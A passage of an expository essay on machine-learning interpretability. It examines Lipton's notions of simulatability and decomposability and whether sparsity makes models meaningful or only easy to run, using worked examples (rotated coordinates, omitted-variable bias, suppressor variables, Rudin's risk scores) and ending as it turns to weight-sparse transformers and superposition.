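| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed | Colour, for a car's top speed |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | Mean heart rate, shown with the recorded signal | A missing reading that someone filled in without marking it |
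| Simulatable | The reader could recalculate it from the raw data | Total miles travelled per year | "Yearly miles travelled", which could be a total, an average or a trend |

Here "simulatable" describes a single feature, while in Lipton's scheme it describes a whole model. The list also includes properties that matter mainly for accuracy, such as being in the format the model requires, and these often conflict with the other properties. For instance, standardising a feature may improve the predictions but make the feature harder to understand.

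The properties a feature needs depend on the reader. Zytek and colleagues find that developers and theorists usually want to see the features exactly as the model uses them. Decision makers, such as social workers, want features in the language of their own work. People affected by the predictions rarely know about machine learning and often don't know the field where the model is used. Ethicists may need either form, depending on what they are checking.

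Even among decision makers, no one kind of feature suited everyone. In online education, the most useful features were broad concepts like "participation", which combined hours of video watched with homework attempts. Surgeons predicting complications after heart operations found the original signals easier to interpret than some summaries, such as averages. Security analysts looking for malicious software preferred the relevant lines of the network logs to features calculated from the logs, because they could act on the lines.

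Most of these observations come from the researchers' collaborations with small groups. They don't show how common each problem is, and Zytek and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete. But the observations do show that whether a model is decomposable can depend on the person. A developer may be able to explain every part of a model when a social worker cannot explain hundreds of them.

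### Every part or some parts

Murdoch and colleagues define a related property, modularity. A model is modular if a person can interpret one or more meaningful portions of its prediction process independently. Additive models are modular, and so are probabilistic models that treat some quantities as independent of others. Murdoch and colleagues also include some neural networks, such as those with an attention mechanism, which calculates how much weight to give each piece of the input. However, they say this gives only limited insight into the network.

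Such a network would fail Lipton's test, which requires an explanation of each part. Murdoch and colleagues require explanations of only some parts, and they expect models to be modular to different degrees. Their weaker standard is easier to apply to large models, but calling a model modular doesn't indicate how much of it remains unexplained.

Lipton's test and modularity also differ on whether a part must make sense without the others. Lipton does not require this, so a question deep inside a decision tree passes his test if someone can put it into plain words. The question does less well on modularity, because its effect depends on the answers that led to it. The curves of an additive model pass both tests.

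Billa and colleagues use Lipton's word "decomposability" with a meaning closer to modularity. They call a model decomposable if people can analyse its components independently, and they drop the condition that the components have intuitive explanations. For example, an analyst can establish that raising x12 by one unit raises the prediction by 0.4 without studying the other coefficients. By their definition, the model might be decomposable even if nobody knows what x12 is.

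### Can anyone measure it?

Simulatability is fairly easy to test, because a person who runs a model by hand gets either the right answer or the wrong one. There is no agreed test for whether a part of a model has an intuitive explanation. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 gave even a brief definition or measure of interpretability, and only one measured it directly by studying users. In that study, 35 people recruited online saw each feature's definition and formula, then calculated its value on new data. This tests whether people can compute a feature, which they could do without knowing why it matters.

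Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) tried to cover both of Lipton's notions in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They generated 1,000 random formulas with up to four variables, using arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each respondent to their online survey answered eight four-option questions, half about simulatability and half about decomposability, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

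The simulatability questions asked for the output of a formula at given values, or for the graph that matched it. One asked for the approximate value of

$$\frac{5x_1 + 1}{\cos(x_2 - 3.14)}$$

when $x_1$ is 8 and $x_2$ is 6.28. The top is 41 and the bottom is about −1, so the answer is −41. For decomposability, respondents had to describe how a formula behaves when one variable moves through a range and the others stay fixed. For example, they had to say whether $5\sqrt{\sin(x - 3.14)}$ is bounded and always defined for $x$ between −1 and 1. It is bounded but not always defined, because the sine is negative for most positive values of $x$ and a negative number has no real square root.

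The researchers advertised the survey to university departments, on Twitter and on a Reddit forum about mathematics, and received 2,672 answers from 334 people. They then pooled the two kinds of question, on the assumption that both were equally good measures of interpretability. For each group of similar formulas, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence. A linear model fitted to the 73 groups with at least ten answers predicts the resulting score, in per cent, as

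$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_{\text{o}} - 3.4\,n_{\text{nao}} - 4.5\,n_{\text{naoc}} .$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the formula, counting every variable, constant and operation, and $n_{\text{o}}$ is the number of operations. $n_{\text{nao}}$ is the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines, and $n_{\text{naoc}}$ is the number of times one of these acts directly on the result of another. Adding one more variable to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two to the length and one to the operations. Taking the sine of an expression lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the expression is itself a cosine.

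The model accounts for about half of the variation in the scores, so its estimates are rough. They still suggest that the kind of operation matters much more than the formula's length, which fits the previous section's doubts about counting every step as equally hard. The researchers also used the score to guide a search for formulas that fit real data. This search typically found formulas with fewer non-arithmetic operations than a search that only kept formulas short, though they were often slightly longer. The researchers judged these formulas more interpretable by inspection but did not test them on people.

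The survey pooled answers to the simulatability and decomposability questions, so it cannot show whether the properties that make a formula hard to simulate also make it hard to decompose. The researchers published the answers, so others could separate the two kinds of question. But even separate results would reveal little about decomposability in Lipton's sense, which requires a model's inputs to have meanings. The variables were anonymous, so no formula met that requirement. The decomposability questions tested whether respondents could work out how an expression behaves, a skill they also needed for the simulatability questions.

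Curves can also be measured. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading curves from additive models on a nine-point scale, after excluding 26 others who failed a short test of reading line graphs. The number of kinks in a curve, where it switches between rising and falling, explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings of 144 curves. That is a strong result for such a simple count, although averaging the ratings of at least 12 people for each curve hides any disagreement among them. The researchers removed the context from the plots to isolate the effect of shape, so nobody could judge whether a curve made sense as an account of, say, age and risk. Ratings of perceived effort also don't show whether people read the curves correctly.

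A better approach is to ask people to use the parts. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) had 25 participants estimate how much a feature contributed to a particular prediction, and work out how the prediction would change if a feature changed. These tasks have right answers and apply to one part at a time. But the study's comparison between types of model is weak because the new type always came first. In a fuller test, participants would also say what each part stands for, and someone who knows the subject would check their answers.

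### Intuitive explanations and true ones

The word "intuitive" could mean that the reader knows what a part refers to, or that the part agrees with what she expects. Zytek and colleagues list these as separate properties, "understandable" and "meaningful". In the child-welfare model, missing dates of birth for the parents considerably lowered the predicted risk to the child. One expert understood this feature but could not imagine that missing dates of birth protected a child.

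Surprising parts like this are often the ones most worth finding. Murdoch and colleagues describe an additive model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, trained on the records of 14,199 patients. One of its terms lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had treated these patients so aggressively that fewer of them died. A hospital using the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. If decomposability required every part to match a doctor's expectations, the model would have failed because of this term, even though the model's readability helped researchers find it. Lipton's definition is more useful if it requires that a doctor be able to tell what the term does, whether or not she agrees with it.

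Conversely, a part can feel right but give a false picture of the model. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that raises a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending if the defendant is black. A developer could fold race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors", which sounds reasonable but hides the model's use of race. Grouping and renaming features can make an explanation easier to read, but the reader no longer sees the model's actual inputs. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned, from relevancy, which is whether it gives a particular audience insight into the problem. Everyone might find "socioeconomic factors" relevant, but it would be an inaccurate description of this model.

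An exact description of a model can mislead someone who takes it for a description of the world. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial data in which one feature, $X_5$, was almost exactly the square of another, $X_3$. Of the two, only $X_5$ affected the outcome directly. They fitted one additive model with $X_5$ and another with $X_3$ in its place. The average errors were 0.528 and 0.539, and the gap was no larger than the variation between training runs. Each model's curves describe that model correctly, but the first model's curves show an effect of $X_5$ and the second's show an effect of $X_3$.

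Choosing the most readable of such models doesn't settle which account is right. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) examines which of several equally accurate additive models best suits a given user, which is a sensible question if the aim is only to understand the predictions. When the aim is to learn about the data, Zhang and colleagues prefer to show experts a set of models rather than one, because an expert may know from other evidence which feature has a causal role.

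## Does sparsity make a model's parts meaningful, or only make it easy to run?

Developers who want a readable model often start by making it sparse. A model with fewer terms takes less time to work through, so sparsity should help with simulatability. Many researchers also expect it to make the model's parts meaningful. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) reviewed work on equation discovery, where algorithms search measurements for formulas like those in physics textbooks. It found that most researchers in the field treated "sparse" and "interpretable" as the same thing, often without defining "interpretable".

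Inferring from a model's sparsity that its parts are meaningful would be reasonable if every simulatable model were also decomposable, because any model short enough to run by hand would then have meaningful parts.

### Does one property contain the other?

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) adopts Lipton's three levels of transparency but nests them, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton defined the levels separately. He thought a linear model could be decomposable but have too many features to be simulatable, or be simulatable but have features too heavily engineered for it to be decomposable.

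We can test the nested version with a small invented model. Suppose a bank refuses a loan whenever this score is above 5:

$$2x_4 - 3x_{12} + x_{31} - 1 .$$

An applicant whose three values are 6, 1.5 and 2 scores 12 − 4.5 + 2 − 1 = 8.5, and the bank turns her down. She can check the arithmetic in six steps, which takes about half a minute at five seconds a step. But if a clerk had typed 1.5 for x12 when the true value was 15, the correct score would be −32, and she should have had the loan. She could not spot the error, because nobody has told her what x12 measures. The model is simulatable in Lipton's sense but not decomposable.

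Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid this counterexample because their definition of simulatability requires meaningful features. In their classification, a linear model is simulatable only if its features are "human readable", and a decision tree only if people can easily understand what its features mean. By that standard the loan score isn't simulatable, and their nesting is true by definition. But sparsity then can't guarantee simulatability either, since setting some weights to zero doesn't reveal what the remaining features measure. Under either definition, the meaning of the features has to come from something other than sparsity.

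The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues isn't consistent on this point. In discussing linear regression, they write that complicated engineered features leave a model far from decomposable, while excessive size puts its simulatability in doubt. In that passage, each property fails for its own reason, much as in Lipton's account.

Nobody disputes that a model can also be decomposable without being simulatable. A linear model might price houses in pounds from 2,000 ordinary facts, such as the floor area, the age of the boiler and the distance to the nearest school. Working out one prediction by hand would take 4,000 steps and more than five and a half hours, so the model isn't simulatable. It isn't sparse either, but it is decomposable, because an estate agent can question the amount any one fact contributes to the price without looking at the others.

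### The number of terms depends on the coordinates

The loan score had few terms because someone chose three features and discarded the rest. There is another way to get a short model, which discards nothing. Take a linear model with two features,

$$f = 3a + 4b ,$$

and replace $a$ and $b$ with two new features,

$$u = \frac{3a+4b}{5}, \qquad v = \frac{3b-4a}{5} .$$

On a graph, this turns the axes so that one of them points in the direction in which $f$ rises fastest. The change loses no information, because anyone can recover the original features from $a = (3u-4v)/5$ and $b = (4u+3v)/5$. In the new coordinates the model is

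$$f = 5u .$$

The weight on $v$ is now exactly zero, so only one non-zero weight remains. When $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the original formula gives 6 + 4 = 10. The new features are $u = 2$ and $v = -1$, so $5u$ is also 10.

The same trick works for every linear model. If the weights are $w_1, \dots, w_p$ and $L$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, then dividing the whole weighted sum by $L$ gives a single feature whose weight is $L$. Even a model with a million genomic features would become a model with one term. A change of coordinates can also add terms, as when the one-term model $5a$ becomes $3u - 4v$. So the number of non-zero weights depends on both the model and the basis, the coordinates used to write its inputs. A small number doesn't show that the terms mean anything, since a change of basis can reduce it to one without helping anyone understand the model.

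Sometimes the new feature is meaningful. Suppose a model adds a patient's systolic blood pressure to twice the diastolic pressure. A third of that sum is a standard approximation to the mean arterial pressure, which doctors already use, so writing the model with one term makes it easier to read. If $a$ were age and $b$ were cholesterol, $u$ would be a mixture unfamiliar to doctors. The algebra is the same in both cases, so it takes medical knowledge to tell whether the new feature is meaningful.

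The dependence of sparsity on the choice of coordinates arguably matters little when the features are things like age and number of previous arrests, because the measurements fix the coordinates before anyone fits a model. It matters more when an algorithm chooses the coordinates. The best-known method in equation discovery, SINDy ("sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics"), starts from a library of candidate terms and looks for a few that together reproduce how a system changes over time. In a later version, an autoencoder, which is a neural network that compresses many measurements into a few numbers, learns the variables while SINDy finds the equation. Rowan and Doostan quote the researchers' claim that the resulting models are "sparse and hence interpretable". But if the algorithm can look for variables that make the equation short, a short equation is weak evidence that the variables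 correspond to anything physical. Rowan and Doostan object to another study that called equations in such variables interpretable without indicating how anyone could interpret the variables.

Rowan and Doostan contrast this with work that admitted only terms with a known physical meaning to the library, so that sparsity selects among terms a physicist already understands. They think interpretability in the physical sciences should mean understanding the mechanism behind a formula, and they conclude that sparsity is sometimes not an asset. They also doubt whether a discovery can be both novel and interpretable when prior knowledge is lacking.

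Researchers in the field like to compare their results to Kepler's laws of planetary motion. His third law is $T^2 = d^3$, where $T$ is the planet's year in Earth years and $d$ is its average distance from the Sun in multiples of the Earth's. Anyone with a calculator can use it. For Mars, $d$ is 1.524, which gives the correct $T$ of 1.88 years. Both quantities have a plain meaning, but nobody could explain the exponents until Newton derived them from gravity. Rowan and Doostan's standard is so demanding that the law would seem to have been uninterpretable for most of a century, although astronomers found it extremely useful. It is simpler to say that the law's quantities had a meaning from the start and its exponents were explained later.

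### What happens to the other weights when a feature goes

Even if the coordinates stay fixed and every feature has a plain name, dropping some features can change what a reader learns from the rest.

Take two standardised features, $a$ and $b$, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $r$ be the correlation between them, and let the outcome be $y = a + b$. A model with both features gives each a weight of 1. To find the weight on $a$ after a developer drops $b$, split $b$ into the part that $a$ predicts and a remainder $e$ that is uncorrelated with $a$:

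$$b = ra + e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = a + b = (1+r)\,a + e .$$

Since $e$ is uncorrelated with $a$, the best-fitting weight on $a$ is $1 + r$. If the correlation is 0.8, the weight rises from 1 to 1.8, because $a$ also stands in for most of $b$. The weight would stay at 1 only if the two features were uncorrelated. The shorter model still does well by the usual measures, accounting for 90% of the variation in $y$.

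The weight's sign can change too. If $y = a + 2b$ and the correlation is −0.8, the same steps give $a$ a weight of $1 + 2r = -0.6$. Raising $a$ by one unit then raises the full model's prediction by 1 but lowers the short model's by 0.6.

A sensible algorithm wouldn't produce that particular model, because $b$ alone predicts $y$ much better than $a$ alone (80% of the variation against 20%). With two features, the better single predictor always keeps the sign it has in the full model, but with more features it may not. Let $y$ be the sum of five standardised features: $a$, and four others that are uncorrelated with one another but each have a correlation of −0.45 with $a$. Every weight in the full model is 1. The best model with a single term uses $a$, which accounts for 46% of the variation against 22% for any of the others, and gives it a weight of $1 - 4 \times 0.45 = -0.8$. The lasso would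 also choose $a$ first, with a negative weight. So an algorithm that works correctly can produce a model with one plainly named feature whose weight has the opposite sign from its weight in the full model.

In Lipton's example, flu vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The following invented figures for 2,000 people show how this can happen.

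| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people who caught flu | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger people who caught flu | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone who caught flu | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

The vaccine halves the risk in each age group. But older people are more likely to have the vaccine and more likely to catch flu, so the vaccinated have the higher rate overall. A linear model whose only feature is vaccination gives that feature a weight of +1.2 percentage points. Adding a feature for old age changes the weight to −6 percentage points.

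Both weights are correct. The first is the marginal slope, the average difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people when nothing else about them is known. A pharmacist who knows only that a customer has had the vaccine should estimate the risk at 8.4%. But it is wrong to read the +1.2 as the effect of the vaccine, or as a comparison between people of the same age, because a coefficient holds fixed only the other features in the model, and the short model has none.

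### Weights on features that predict nothing

It would be wrong to conclude that the full model is always the easier one to read. An example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concerns a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high for that patient. Suppose, purely for illustration, that normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and that risk depends on the excess over this. The model then computes

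$$\text{pressure} - 0.5 \times \text{age} - 100 .$$

Age has a negative weight, although the disease is equally common among the old and the young. Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor variable. It has no association with the outcome by itself, but it improves predictions because it removes irrelevant variation from another feature.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example of a sparse model whose weights can mislead. One feature is $x_1 = s + d$, where $s$ is the quantity to predict and $d$ is a disturbance, and the other is $x_2 = d$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so ranking features by the size of their weights would make the two equally important, even though $x_2$ contains only the disturbance. The model has just two terms and is easy to compute by hand. Removing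 $x_2$ would make it sparser and eliminate the puzzling weight, but the model would be much less accurate. If $s$ and $d$ are independent and have equal variance, the best linear model using $x_1$ alone has a weight of 0.5 and accounts for only half of the variance in $s$.

According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), such examples refute the widespread view (it cites Rudin, among others) that linear models are easy to interpret. They do show that Lipton's description of weights as strengths of association between each feature and the outcome is false for a suppressor. But a weight can still be read as a comparison between cases that are equal on the other features. Two patients aged 40 and 70 may both have a pressure of 140. That is 20 above normal for the younger patient and 5 above normal for the older one, so at the same pressure the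 older patient is at lower risk. A doctor who knew that the −0.5 weight on age compares patients with equal blood pressure could explain it in one sentence.

The flu and blood pressure examples are two ends of a scale. In a model with one feature, the weight measures only that feature's association with the outcome. As the developer adds features, each weight comes closer to the effect of changing one feature while many others stay the same. A sparse model with five terms is somewhere in between. To tell where, the reader needs to know which correlated features the developer left out, and the model doesn't list them.

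### When a sparse model is still slow to run

Sparsity doesn't always make a model simulatable, even though that is easier to achieve than decomposability. Sparsity is the proportion of weights that are zero, but the work of running a model by hand depends on the number that aren't. A model of a million genomic features with 99.9% of its weights at zero still has 1,000 terms, and working out one prediction takes 2,000 steps, or nearly three hours. The lasso model of child-abuse reports that Zytek and colleagues studied had more than 400 features to choose from. If it had kept only half of them, a social worker would have needed over half an hour to check one score.

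Computing the features also takes work. In the rotated model $f = 5u$, a person needs four steps to calculate $u$ from $a$ and $b$ and a fifth to multiply by 5, while the original formula takes three steps in total. The gap grows with the number of measurements. Suppose a developer applies principal component analysis to 100 measurements, keeps the three most useful mixtures and fits a linear model to them. Each mixture takes 100 multiplications and 99 additions, so the three-term model, which is the sparse one by the usual count, takes 603 steps from the raw data, or about 50 minutes. Since each mixture is a weighted sum, the same model can also be written with one weight for each original measurement. That version gives identical predictions in 200 steps, or about 17 minutes.

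Sparsity makes a model easy to run if the absolute number of remaining terms is small and the person already has the value of each feature or can easily get it. A patient's age meets the second condition, but a mixture of 100 measurements meets it only if a computer supplies the value, and then the person is checking only the last few steps of the calculation.

### The case for sparsity

Rudin, the best-known advocate of sparse models, calls interpretability a domain-specific notion in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), an earlier version of the paper cited in previous sections. She argues for sparsity partly because human memory is limited, but also because a sparse model lets people see how the variables act jointly, and not just one at a time.

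One of her examples is a score that estimates a person's risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. An algorithm chose both its features and its points.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |

A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, 0 means 26.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, has 2 points. Because the whole model is visible at once, a reader can also compare combinations of features. A 22-year-old with no prior arrests has 1 point, and so does a 45-year-old with five. A judge may doubt that these two people are equally risky, and can object. Noticing such a match would take much longer in an additive model with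 46 curves, even if each curve were clear. This advantage also depends on the feature names. If someone relabelled the features x1 to x5, the totals would stay the same, but the judge would have no basis for objecting.

In Rudin's view, a short model also makes omissions obvious. She compares COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in US courts, with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS may use more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin the two have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions in that county. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know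 this. A judge reading the three rules could see immediately that they leave it out too, and allow for it.

Correlated features limit this benefit. Rudin notes that age and criminal history were correlated with race in all the data sets she had worked with. A reader of the three rules can see that race isn't among the inputs. But, as derived earlier, when a developer leaves out a feature that predicts the outcome, the weights on correlated features absorb part of its contribution. No one can tell from the list alone how much of the importance of prior offences comes from the offences themselves rather than from something correlated with them, such as how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood.

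In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) state that people who build models would not generally equate interpretability with sparsity, which is often only one component of it. They also hold that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, and that there is no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. These two claims would contradict each other if interpretability and sparsity were the same thing.

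They also restrict the type of data for which sparsity is useful. Sparsity is usually part of what makes a model interpretable for tabular data, by which they mean data in which every feature is meaningful. In photographs, each feature is the brightness of one pixel, and they ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. For images, Rudin prefers networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as the face or tail feathers of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. A bird-watcher can follow this sum even if she could never calculate the similarities herself. The network describes the picture by parts of birds instead of pixels, and bird-watchers already think in those parts.

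So Rudin's position is that a reader can take in all of a short model at once when its features already mean something to her. That is a good reason to prefer sparse models in medicine and criminal justice, but it doesn't justify concluding that a model is interpretable because it is sparse, an inference Rowan and Doostan found in equation discovery.

### Checking that the list is stable

Murdoch and colleagues recommend sparsity when the analyst believes that only a few of the available features matter. If that belief is correct, a sparse model is easier to read and can also predict better, and the analyst may interpret the size and direction of each weight. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting the weights if small changes in the data alter which features the model keeps.

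The advice matters because, when two features are nearly interchangeable, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other more or less by chance. In the example with $y = a + b$ and a correlation of 0.8, both features are equally good, so a developer who refits the model on different samples will sometimes get $a$ and sometimes $b$. A fit that keeps only $a$ is therefore poor evidence that $a$ matters and $b$ doesn't.

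But the check does nothing about the weight itself. Whenever the one-term model uses $a$, the best-fitting weight will be close to 1.8, and more data will bring it closer. Similarly, a developer could refit the flu model on a thousand samples and find every time that vaccination went with a slightly higher risk. Stability shows that a pattern in the data is real, but the reader still has to know what comparison the pattern reflects.

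Sometimes a short list is enough. Murdoch and colleagues describe a study of gene activity in fruit flies and roundworms that produced too much data for anyone to read through. The researchers used sparsity penalties to cut the possible interactions between genes down to a number that fitted on heatmaps, then confirmed that the results held under different starting points and settings. In work of this kind, biologists use the list to choose candidates for further experiments, which can reveal whether a gene is listed only because it is correlated with the one that matters.

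### Short reasons from long models

Someone refused a loan usually cares only about her own case and may never see the model. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, argue that the right measure of sparsity for her is the amount of information critical to her decision, which they call decision sparsity, rather than the number of terms in the whole model.

*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Sparse Explanation Value, which is the smallest number of features that one must change to a reference's values to reverse a model's decision. The reference is a typical case with the opposite outcome, such as the average applicant whom the model considers low-risk. For example, suppose an applicant rents her home, wants to borrow more than 10,000 and left education after high school, and the model rates her high-risk.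 If changing "renting" to "owning" makes the rating low, her value is 1. With $p$ features, the method looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision among $2^p$ combinations of changed and unchanged features.

A large model can still do well on this measure. In a decision tree, the value is 1 whenever a different answer to one question on the case's path leads directly to an endpoint with the opposite prediction. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 questions, but if every final question separates approvals from refusals, each refused applicant is one answer away from approval. Sun and colleagues also applied the measure to small neural networks and to boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. When they searched a set of almost equally accurate sparse trees for those with the lowest average value, they found trees that averaged 1.00.

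These explanations come from the model's actual predictions, so they avoid the risk that an approximation misdescribes the model, but they have other weaknesses. The number depends on the reference. For one applicant in a data set on home-equity loans, it was 3 with the average low-risk applicant as the reference, and 1 with a method designed for trees. The suggested change may also be absurd. Sun and colleagues imagine telling a 21-year-old with a three-year credit history that a fifteen-year history would have reversed the decision, which would require her to have had credit at the age of six. They therefore look for references closer to each applicant and for changes that would make the applicant resemble real people in the approved group. They acknowledge that causal links between features can rule out some changes, because one feature may not be able to change while another stays fixed.

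Decision sparsity also depends on the coordinates. Suppose a bank refuses anyone for whom $f = 3a + 4b$ is at least 5. An applicant has $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and the reference has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Her score of 10 falls to 7 if only $a$ changes and to 6 if only $b$ does, so she needs both changes and her decision sparsity is 2. In the rotated coordinates, changing $u$ to the reference's value of 0.6 lowers the score to 3, so her decision sparsity is 1 and the bank could give her a single reason, though she couldn't understand it.

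Readable names don't fully solve this problem. In the home-equity data, one of the features that the explanations change is the "external risk estimate", which in one version has to rise from 69 to 81. The name is clear enough, but it refers to a score that someone else has calculated, so the applicant would need an explanation of another model to understand why hers is 69.

### When a longer model is easier to interpret

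Rudin has said that simpler, interpretable models would be better than black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Responding to the abstract of one of her talks, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked whether it would make sense to separate "simpler" from "interpretable". He argued that in social and environmental science, a more complicated model can be more interpretable because it adjusts for more factors. In political polling, for example, he finds an estimate that accounts for respondents' education easier to explain than one that doesn't. He saw no real advantage in being able to write such a model on an index card. Rudin agreed, replying that her definition of interpretability depends entirely on the domain and that she also advocates interpretable neural networks for computer vision. Her talk dealt with sparse models because she finds them useful for problems in medicine, criminal justice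 and energy reliability.

Some invented numbers show what he meant. Suppose half of all voters are graduates, and 60% of graduates and 40% of other voters support a candidate, so her true support is 50%. Graduates are more willing to answer polls, so they make up 70% of the sample. The simplest model has one number, the sample average, which is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. A model that includes education has an estimate for each group, and weighting these by each group's share of the electorate gives 50%.

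The 54% is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because it measures support among people who answer polls, in whatever proportions they happened to answer this one. The 50% estimates what the reader wanted to know, and each figure behind it describes a recognisable group of voters. The extra feature makes the model slightly slower to run but gives its parts a clearer meaning.

Adding features doesn't always make a model clearer, however. Suppose a developer adds each person's antibody level to the flu model. If the vaccine protects people only by raising their antibodies, the weight on vaccination will fall to about zero, because vaccination makes no difference among people with equal antibody levels. A reader could easily conclude that the vaccine is useless. If the model is meant to show what the vaccine does, it should include age but not antibody level. The developer has to know how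 vaccines work to make that choice, and the number of terms in the model doesn't help.

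## Does making a neural network sparse give its parts meaning?

In the flu model, age and vaccination had meanings before anyone fitted the model, so sparsity could only keep or drop them. The hidden units of a neural network have no prior meanings, so limiting the number of non-zero weights could change what the units stand for as well as how many connections they have. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, have tested this on small language models.

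A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of text or code, from the tokens before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token. Researchers call the positions in this list channels. Each layer reads some channels, does a calculation and adds the results to the numbers in the list. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layers between the attention layers consist of neurons, hidden units like those in the small network from earlier sections.

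### Why single neurons and weights are hard to describe

Researchers usually try to find out what a neuron does by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. In ordinary language models, these passages often share nothing obvious, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small models on children's stories and had a larger language model describe 100 neurons from each. The larger model then used each description to sort 20 new passages into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. For the smallest ordinary network, it was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

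The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has channels by spreading each feature over several of them. Suppose a network with two channels must record three features, A, B and C. When a feature is present, the network can add the following amounts to the channels.

| Feature | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
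| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each channel by the matching number in that feature's row, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. If only A is present, the channels contain 1 and 0. The sum for A is 1, and the sums for B and C are both −0.5, which becomes zero, so the network recovers all three features correctly from two numbers. If A and B are both present, the channels contain 0.5 and 0.87, and the sums for A and B are only about 0.5 each. The method therefore works well when features rarely occur together, as with most topics in a text.

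Neither channel has a meaning of its own. The first, for example, is positive for A and negative for both B and C. As with the rotated linear model in the previous section, the features are separate in one set of coordinates and mixed in another. The weights are no easier to describe. A neuron that should respond only to A can read the first channel with a weight of 1, but it then also receives −0.5 whenever B is present, although the task requires no connection between B and that neuron. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where the AI company Anthropic publishes interpretability research, calls such connections interference weights, meaning that they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anyone describing a network weight by weight would have to distinguish these weights from the useful ones.

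Korznikov and colleagues also produced superposition deliberately. They took a network whose neurons were mostly easy to describe and trained a much narrower, ordinary layer to reproduce the calculations of one of its layers. Each neuron in the narrow layer mixed about 150 of the original ones. This shows that squeezing a calculation into fewer neurons can make them polysemantic, but large commercial models may have become polysemantic for a different reason.

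### What a limit on weights should change

In the example, the network needs five non-zero weights to write the three features into two channels (one for A, two each for B and C) and five more to read them. With three channels, one per feature, it would need three weights to write and three to read, or six instead of ten. Training that limits the number of non-zero weights but allows plenty of channels should therefore favour one feature per channel.

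Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the general form of this argument and tested it at OpenAI. If each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, it becomes harder for the network to spread a concept across many channels. However, this limit is not defined in terms of human concepts, so only an experiment can show whether the features that a network can easily store under it are also ones that people recognise.

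Sparse weights differ from sparse activations, where most neurons output zero on any given input but may still connect to every channel. In the post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI work, argues that making the weights sparse is a straightforward way to ensure that a network's parts have few interactions and no interference weights, but that such models are very expensive to train.

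### How Gao and colleagues trained and tested sparse networks

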